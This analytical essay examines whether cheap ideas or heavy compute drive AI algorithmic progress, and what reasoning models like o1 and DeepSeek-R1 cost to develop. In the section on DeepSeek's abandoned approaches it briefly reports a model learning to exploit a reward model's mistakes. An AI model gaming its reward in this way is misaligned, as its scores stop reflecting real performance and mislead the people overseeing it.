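Barnett collected the data to test whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. Capping the total operations a developer may use in a given period at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would capping the hardware a developer may own or use at the capacity of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He also thinks that US export controls on chips won't do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

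The two caps together would have been more effective than either alone, because they would have excluded different innovations. PTD-P (2021), a scheme for dividing training among chips, used negligible FLOP but needed hardware equal to about 1,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Renting that many for a day at $2 an hour each would cost only $74,000, but the hardware cap would have made using them together illegal. By Barnett's figures, at most 12 of the 36 innovations would have satisfied both caps.

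These counts may overstate the effect of caps, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. They could also understate it, because some methods show their benefits only in large models, and researchers restricted to small ones might not have known which ideas were worth pursuing. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), there is no public answer to how much a lack of compute holds back leading AI research.

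The caps would also become more restrictive. Barnett expects the median hardware capacity to reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, so a cap of eight would probably exclude much more than half of new work.

### Do researchers need to know more?

An older approach estimates how hard research is from how much researchers have to know. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. If this burden is growing, we would expect papers to cite more earlier work and have more authors, since each person can master only part of the subject.

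In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for two signs of growing difficulty, more references and more co-authors per paper, in 5,186 papers from 12 long-running AI journals and conferences and in 1,422 widely cited AI preprints. Both averages rose between 1983 and 2023, and they rose faster among the preprints. Mathematics and economics show similar trends.

A commenter on *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* thought academic culture was a more likely explanation, since graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by joining each other's projects. The commenter suggested comparing the number of papers with the number of researchers, and guessed that the number of papers had grown faster, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison agreed that the original wording was too strong and called the results a weak update on a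 fairly strong prior.

For computer science as a whole, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in papers to growth in the number of authors, so papers per author have stayed roughly constant. If teams also got larger, each researcher must now appear on more papers, which fits the commenter's explanation quite well.

The trends in references and team size have largely continued. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) studied papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 by 2024, and they could not establish why. The number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024.

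*The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) found that teams have grown across the sciences over the past half-century, not just in AI. But it also found that reference lists in conference papers stayed about the same length from 1970 to 2010, so their growth at NeurIPS is unusual and gives Harrison some support.

Even if the burden of knowledge fully explains the threefold increase in authors per paper over 37 years, its effect on costs is small. That increase is about 3% a year. If each author contributes as much time as before, labour per paper rises at the same rate, while the compute in Barnett's list rises by about 150% a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI, as in other fields, but that it is unclear whether this has slowed AI research yet.

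### Why recent cheap ideas may be missing

Barnett's list could show cheap ideas disappearing even if researchers were finding as many as ever, because recent ones have had little time to prove useful. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a Transformer needs, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem. Epoch AI points out that its benefits became clear only as models grew. Someone compiling a list like Barnett's in 2020 would probably have left it out.

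An example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose researchers produce six cheap ideas and six expensive ones every year. Developers adopt all the expensive ones the same year, because these come with large-scale tests, but adopt only a third of the remaining cheap ones each year. At the end of 2024, a list of adopted ideas would include 4.8 cheap ones from 2021 but only two from 2024. The cheap share would seem to fall from 45% for 2021 to 25% for 2024, even though researchers produced the same mix every year. This bias is substantial, but it would have to be larger to explain a fall from 80% to zero.

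The list also ends too early to include many recent ideas, such as the optimizer Muon, which appeared in late 2024. Repeating Barnett's study with the open models of 2026 would be a good test. If cheap ideas from 2023 and 2024 turned up in them, slow adoption would explain much of the apparent decline.

Recent innovations probably also look more expensive because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the eight innovations from 2024, and a sixth comes from Meta's report on Llama 3. Both companies can afford large experiments. Most people wouldn't count one of DeepSeek's five as a discovery, because it only confirmed that a 2022 method for teaching models to fill in missing text worked in DeepSeek's own models.

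Researchers may also use more compute simply because they have more. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more operations in their experiments, and he stresses that his figures do not show the minimum number of operations an innovation required. A team with 1,000 chips will probably test an idea on bigger models than a team with eight, even if a smaller test would have been convincing.

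Barnett also left out post-training. He notes that it has generally used much less compute than pretraining, so its innovations may have been cheaper to develop. If researchers have moved towards post-training since 2023, a list restricted to pretraining will omit a growing number of cheap innovations.

One bias in the other direction may make the decline look less steep than it was. Barnett counted only ideas still in use in 2023 or 2024, which left out older ones that had been replaced by something better, so the early years may have produced more cheap ideas than his list shows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which made a few old ideas more valuable, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

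### Failed attempts

Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that researchers published, which can account for a small share of a project's compute. The French laboratory Kyutai gave outside researchers the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. Ablations and safety tests for the published paper took 11%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and design and tuning 71%.

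An estimate from the paper alone would therefore have covered about 15% of the compute, understating the cost almost sevenfold. If the same were true of Barnett's innovations from 2024, their median cost would rise from $270,000 to about $1.8 million, well above the $1 million threshold. But Moshi was a whole new product, and a single change to an existing method should need much less exploration. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that Moshi's main model took about 40 times as much compute in total as its final run, compared with only 6.5 times for the fairly standard language model it built on.

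Projects that failed completely would raise the cost further. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) mentions an effort in which AI generated about 5,000 research ideas and only 21 led to genuine innovations. If testing each idea had cost $1,000, each success would have cost about $240,000.

Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, so they understate the cost of finding innovations in every year. This distorts the trend only if the failure rate changes. The rate probably rises as a field matures, but Barnett's method can't detect that. In the record model, for example, failures become more common while each successful attempt stays as cheap as before, so his figures would show no change.

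### Secrecy

Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large fraction of the innovations behind language models, according to *Who is leading in AI?*. OpenAI and Google have since become much less open. OpenAI and much of the industry began keeping their training procedures secret with GPT-3, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes. By early 2024, Semafor reported that Google had shared little about how its Gemini models work. Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, and current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked or delayed their papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

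John Ioannidis, who studies how scientists work, and his team searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above $1 billion. 许 reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had led five or more papers or preprints. The search did not cover blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it somewhat understates how much they publish.

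Secrecy makes recent discoveries look rarer than they are. Its effect on their apparent cost is harder to judge. The companies that publish least have the most compute, so the hidden discoveries may be unusually expensive. But companies have a particularly good reason to hide cheap discoveries, because a rival could copy one in a week. I suspect companies are hiding many discoveries of both kinds, and nobody outside them can tell which kind is more common.

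METR's *Q* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up discovery. The public record of algorithmic optimization shows no clear acceleration, but AI companies have repeatedly announced efficiency gains they found internally with their own AI tools.

Some AI innovations don't stay secret for long. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Releasing a product shows rivals at least that it is possible. But customers see a better optimizer or data filter only as a slightly better or cheaper model, so such an idea could stay out of the public record for years.

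## How much do cheap ideas contribute to progress?

Barnett's figures cover what researchers spent on an idea, but not how much the idea improved AI. Estimates of the gain from better methods range from about 17% a year to fourfold a year. Much of that gap comes from different ways of counting. Only some estimates include better training data. The estimates also differ in whether they credit ideas or compute when an old idea becomes more valuable because companies train larger models.

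### Halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 months, which would be a fivefold efficiency gain each year, to 14 months, which would be a 1.8-fold gain.

The paper fits a formula to results for 231 models on standard test texts. In the formula, loss falls as a model gets more parameters (weights), more training data or a later publication date. Each extra year has the same effect as enlarging the model and its dataset by a fixed percentage. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model trains on. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each halve every 16 months, the compute needed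 halves every eight months.

This rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive, because no gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold. Their formula also can't separate better data from better use of the same data, and it gives one overall rate without identifying which ideas produced it. In a separate calculation, they estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46.

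Even by this estimate, new ideas contributed less than added compute and data. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Epoch AI attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data, and the rest to new algorithms.

### Looking for the missing ideas

If better methods brought a 22,000-fold gain, it should be possible to find them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for them with ablations. The researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

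Most components made little difference. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word order, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate results) gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for changing the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

The combined gain was smaller still. Multiplying the separate results predicts that a Transformer with four older components should need 3.55 times the compute of a modern one. When the researchers trained such a model, it needed only 1.33 times as much. Network components work best with the parts they were designed for, so an old component can reduce performance more in a modern model than in an old one. Estimates that multiply gains from separate ablations are therefore likely to be too high.

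The modern Transformer's total advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at this scale. The paper also uses rough figures from other studies for three things that are hard to test in small models: better datasets (3-fold), better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold). Multiplying all four figures gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

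### How one old idea can look like steady invention

The paper attributes most of the gap to scale-dependent innovations. Its experiments give these two formulas, where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below:

- Modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer has a larger exponent, so it benefits more from each increase in compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer.

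| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Every row compares the same two designs. Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer, never improves it, and every 18 months trains a model with ten times more compute. Although nobody has invented anything, efficiency will seem to improve by about 80% a year if we compare each new model with an LSTM, but not if we compare it with an earlier Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes these comparisons using the historical growth in compute and finds gains of 63% a year against the LSTM and zero against a standard Transformer.

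The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that both should grow at similar rates. By the formulas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switching to the Chinchilla rule saves only about 20% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times as efficient at 10²³.

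At 2023 compute levels, the paper now attributes a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and the remaining ideas for 12%. An earlier version put the combined share of the two big changes at 91% for a larger training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that did the work.

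These totals are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight old chips, and the result for 2023 requires extending the lines to training runs about a hundred thousand times larger. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% wider or narrower than measured, the total could be from 485 to nearly 36,000. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the formula predicts. The central estimate is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which leaves room for better data and many small ideas. But the two big changes account for most of the gain across this range.

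Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate progress without larger training runs. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain up to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of it would have come from the Transformer. Forethought also suspects that the paper understates how much gains depend on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but of two studies on how these networks scale, one found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

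### Do small ideas help at every scale?

A cheap idea is most useful to a small research group if it works equally well in small and large models, because the group can then trust its own experiments. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several ideas on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

The researchers expected three of the ideas to help at any scale: layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention. Together these gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model. Two ideas meant for larger systems increased the compute that the smaller model needed. Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled it, and multi-query attention raised it by about half. In the larger model, both left the compute needed almost unchanged.

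But the gain from the three "any scale" ideas fell to 1.8 in the larger model, a big drop for a model only about twice the size. These ideas could matter less as models grow. The drop could also result from stopping early, since Sanderson and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and the full-size model needs about 600,000. A method that mainly speeds up the start of training would look better in such a test than in a finished model. Either way, 3.5 is a poor estimate of the gain from these ideas in a leading model.

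The same test also misses much of FlashAttention's benefit because it counts only FLOP. FlashAttention performs the same operations, so its compute-equivalent gain was about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. That saves a developer who rents chips by the hour about a third of the bill.

### Better data or better models?

None of these ablations tested training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe, and trained models using different combinations of the two. They then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

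At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over 2019 data, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over GPT-2's. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined improvement. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better dataset helped old and new recipes about equally.

The training text used in 2019 was easy to improve on. GPT-2's developers used web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the public copy of that collection has only about 9 billion tokens. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and some use a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

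Patel and Han warn that clean data probably matters less for large models than tests on small ones suggest. A large model can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the good parts, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must train on the same pages repeatedly, which eventually works worse than training on new pages of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high enough compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

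Small-scale tests probably understate the value of improvements to model recipes. According to Patel and Han, much model research mainly made large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out. A trick that prevents these problems may do nothing for a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP but can be indispensable at 10²⁵.

Whether better data counts as a cheap idea depends on where it comes from. A new filter probably counts, since a small team can build a classifier and check it with short training runs. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) reports that companies also pay experts billions of dollars a year to write examples. Those examples improve models because companies buy so many of them, so paying for them is more like buying extra compute than making a discovery.

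### Compute and ideas at the frontier

Small experiments can't show what drives the performance of the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to estimate how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, depended on its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

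They calculate that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of their data, to GPT-4.5. That increase was more than enough to account for the whole improvement between the two models.

This share for compute is probably too high. GPT-4 was already available in the first period and had used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so the comparison starts well below the frontier. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate and more than ten times the level implied by the historical growth of the largest runs. If frontier compute grew 20-fold over those two years, it would account for about 1.0 of log-odds in the same regression, against 0.7 for methods that spread across the industry, a split of about 60 to 40. However, when Mertens and colleagues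 repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, they still found that compute mattered most.

The methods that all developers shared brought a 7.5-fold gain in a little over a year and a half, or about 3.5-fold a year. This rate is far above those from the ablations, perhaps because it includes better data and training on exam-style questions. In the regression, the entire gain came before mid-2024, with none detected in the next nine months. This could be an early sign of ideas running out, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error are wide and the study excludes reasoning models, where much of the industry's effort was going by then.

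Differences between developers were even larger, with some needing up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Within a single company, the models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these gaps probably come from distillation, which hides the compute that went into the larger model, and from models that specialise in other tasks, rather than from undiscovered or secret ideas.

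### Tenfold in eight years, or fourfold every year?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes from this evidence that ideas have contributed rather little. He thinks the Transformer was a huge improvement, but that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together brought less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30% a year. He attributes a two- to threefold improvement to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold to the five smaller changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and about twofold to tricks that the paper left out. He says he wrote this quickly, and he has never trained a language model.

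Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see unpublished methods, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of about twofold and occasionally one of about tenfold.

Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but because the chips are hard to connect, it can use only 40% of their capacity instead of 60%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%, so the company can do twice as much useful computation as it could with the original chips. If it records a twofold gain in compute and a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, it will report a threefold improvement. The engineers' work was real and may have been quite cheap, but it recovered lost capacity that the twofold gain in compute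 already includes.

He also argues that Amodei's rate implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he finds unbelievable. This seems a little unfair, because Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate rose smoothly between the two over seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. Amodei may also have been counting better hardware. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, other improvements would need to contribute only about 2.7-fold a year to make the total fourfold.

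Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, but the total without hardware is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han's two gains together also come to about 1.9-fold a year, so two quite different comparisons give a similar overall pace for small models, although the shares remain doubtful.

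The strongest reason to think Byrnes's tenfold estimate is too low is that it leaves out reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of thought. This may be the biggest discovery since the Transformer, so an account of high-impact discoveries should include it. Byrnes lists it among important changes that "efficiency" can't describe, and Amodei keeps it separate from his fourfold figure, as a shift to a new kind of scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Including that gain would raise Byrnes's total from tenfold to about a hundredfold, or from about 30% a year to almost 80%.

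### What is left for cheap ideas?

| Source | What the gain includes | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | New methods, possibly with data and hardware | Rate in early 2025 | about 4-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods and data shared by all developers | 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods, data and the growing value of old ideas | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
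| Patel and Han | Model recipes only, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods after the Transformer | 2018–2026 | under 1.33-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Ideas that work equally well at any scale | 2017–2023 | 1.17-fold |

Excluding data and the effects of scale, the gain falls to between 17% and 33% a year. That is equivalent to one 1.5-fold discovery across the whole field every one and a half to two and a half years. Some of that gain comes from many small improvements that wouldn't individually count as high-impact. Most of these estimates rely on published methods, so including companies' secret methods would raise them by an unknown amount.

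Removing the effects of scale also removes most of the credit for the Transformer, which cost just under $1 million to find, by the rough estimate given earlier. If the Transformer keeps that credit, it accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023. The Chinchilla correction accounts for another 16%, but it was probably not cheap, since Byrnes notes that finding it took a series of very large training runs. By this accounting, cheap ideas would have supplied most of the efficiency gains in pretraining, but nearly all of that contribution would come from the Transformer, published in 2017.

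There is no neutral way to divide this credit between the idea and the compute. By the formulas above, an LSTM trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP has a loss of 3.87. Switching to a Transformer lowers the loss to 3.23, and so does keeping the LSTM and using 340 times more compute. A Transformer with 340 times more compute has a loss of 2.68. Over this range, the idea and the compute lower the loss equally, and each alone gives just over half of the combined reduction.

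Scale-dependence also affects who can find the next such idea. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, estimated that ideas needing large amounts of compute have provided perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He concluded that companies with the most compute have a large research advantage, which would also make a software intelligence explosion harder. The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed, arguing that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The two big changes differ in how much compute was needed to notice them. The Transformer was already six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so almost anyone could have noticed, but the mistake that the Chinchilla paper corrected was barely visible at 10²⁰ FLOP.

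Josephson replied that leading laboratories now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. But that still fits within a cheap budget. Renting a hundred H100s for a month costs about $144,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and provides about 10²³ FLOP, enough to make a scale-dependent gain like Chinchilla's obvious. A single run of 10²¹ FLOP, where the correction already saves almost half the compute, costs about $1,400. A small group could now afford the dozens of such runs needed to find a similar mistake, if the mistake shows up at that scale and the group thinks to look for it.

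## Was letting models think longer a cheap discovery?

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are the strongest candidate since 2023 for an idea that opened a new way to make models more capable. The best-documented reasoning model was cheap to train, but OpenAI, which built the first, has not said what the discovery cost. The main ingredients were public by 2022, two years before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Either many well-funded researchers overlooked a large gain, or the idea didn't work well until models had improved.

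### From a prompt to a training method

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a long sum immediately, it can use only one token's worth of computation. Writing the intermediate steps first lets it do more computation, and each step can use the results of earlier ones.

In 2022, researchers found that they could get models to think longer just by changing the prompt. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, gives a model a few worked examples or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". It improved arithmetic and common-sense reasoning without extra training, and later work found that it helped more as models got larger. DeepSeek traces this history in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its own reasoning model.

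Another method was to sample many chains of thought and choose the most common final answer. Suppose each sampled answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Among five answers, the chance of exactly three correct ones is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of four is 25.9%, and the chance of five is 7.8%. Together, these give the majority about a 68% chance of being right, which rises to about 85% with 25 answers.

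Real questions vary in difficulty, which limits the benefit. If the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, its average is still 60%. A vote among five answers raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it on the hard half to 16%, so the overall score falls slightly, to 58%. Voting works better on questions with many possible wrong answers, because the correct answer then only has to be the most common one. But it helps little if the model rarely finds the correct answer.

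Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, started from the company's pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and ignored the reasoning in between. The training rule then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

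score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question.

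R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had not shown it any examples of long reasoning, yet its answers grew to thousands of tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". Some of these changes may simply reflect DeepSeek's doubling of the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when length and accuracy both jumped.

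### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 achieved

OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, described it as the "think step by step" idea applied both in training and in use. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in four steps. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 more examples, and then applied reinforcement learning again.

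The AIME scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* and from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Reasoning training raised these scores far more than voting did. GPT-4o scored much lower with 64 attempts than o1 did with one. Sampling many answers also helped o1, which reached 93% when OpenAI used a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 of its answers.

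The gains extended beyond mathematics, but not evenly. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 51%. R1's rating in programming contests was 2,029, up from 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, R1 scored only about two points higher than V3. OpenAI's human testers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize found only modest scores on its own test.

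The most important result for future progress may be the one shown in two charts in OpenAI's announcement. o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute used on each answer. Developers could now improve a model in two ways without a bigger pretraining run.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. It fits a curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, the central estimate is about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that reasoning training and longer answers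 contributed about equally, which would mean roughly threefold each. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

Even a threefold gain would comfortably count as high-impact. The cost of the idea is harder to settle.

### What did the idea cost?

DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours it used for reasoning training and priced them at $2 each. The table also includes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 at the same price, using the chip-hours in Epoch AI's data.

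| What the money paid for | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 2,664,000 | $5.3 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000, less than 6% of the cost of pretraining the base model. Epoch AI had overestimated it at roughly $1 million, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The cost of the base model is more disputed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The larger figures presumably include more than one training run.

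The cost of the base model shouldn't count towards the cost of the idea if the company would have trained the model anyway, as DeepSeek would have. Someone who started from a free, open model would have paid nothing for it. But a group that had to train its own base model would have spent far more than $1 million, so outsiders could experiment cheaply with reasoning training only once other people had released good enough models.

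Salaries cost more than the chips. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors, and Epoch AI estimates that junior DeepSeek researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If all 18 worked on R1 for six months at $150,000 a year, their time cost $1.35 million, which brings the total to about $1.6 million. But the first convincing demonstration was R1-Zero, and DeepSeek credits two people with showing that rewards for correct answers alone produce long reasoning. Six months of their time plus R1-Zero's training would cost about $350,000.

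These sums leave out the earlier experiments. DeepSeek first tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, and it abandoned at least two other approaches. One used a second model to score each step of the reasoning, but DeepSeek found that correct steps were hard to define and that the main model learned to exploit the second model's mistakes. The other was a tree search like AlphaGo's, which explores many possible continuations. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to evaluate them well enough.

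DeepSeek also had the advantage of going second. It knew from o1 that long reasoning worked, and some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Its costs are therefore only weak evidence of how much it cost to discover the idea.

Available estimates give only a loose upper limit on the cost of o1's reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks early reasoning models most likely needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from, and its speculative estimate for GPT-4o's training compute is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fifth of that would cost about $18 million at recent chip prices. If o1's reasoning training took no more compute than R1's, it cost less than $1 million. The first small experiment that convinced OpenAI's researchers probably cost much less than the finished model, but nobody outside the company knows how many attempts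 failed before it.

Epoch AI concedes that inventing reasoning models may not have required much compute, but considers it significant that OpenAI, which had so much compute, invented them. This is only weak evidence that compute was necessary, because OpenAI also had some of the best researchers and, for much of 2023, the best base model.

Answering users' questions soon costs more than the training did. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost 1.6 cents per answer, so those in about 18 million answers would cost as much as R1's reasoning training. A service with a million users who each ask three such questions a day would reach that number in six days.

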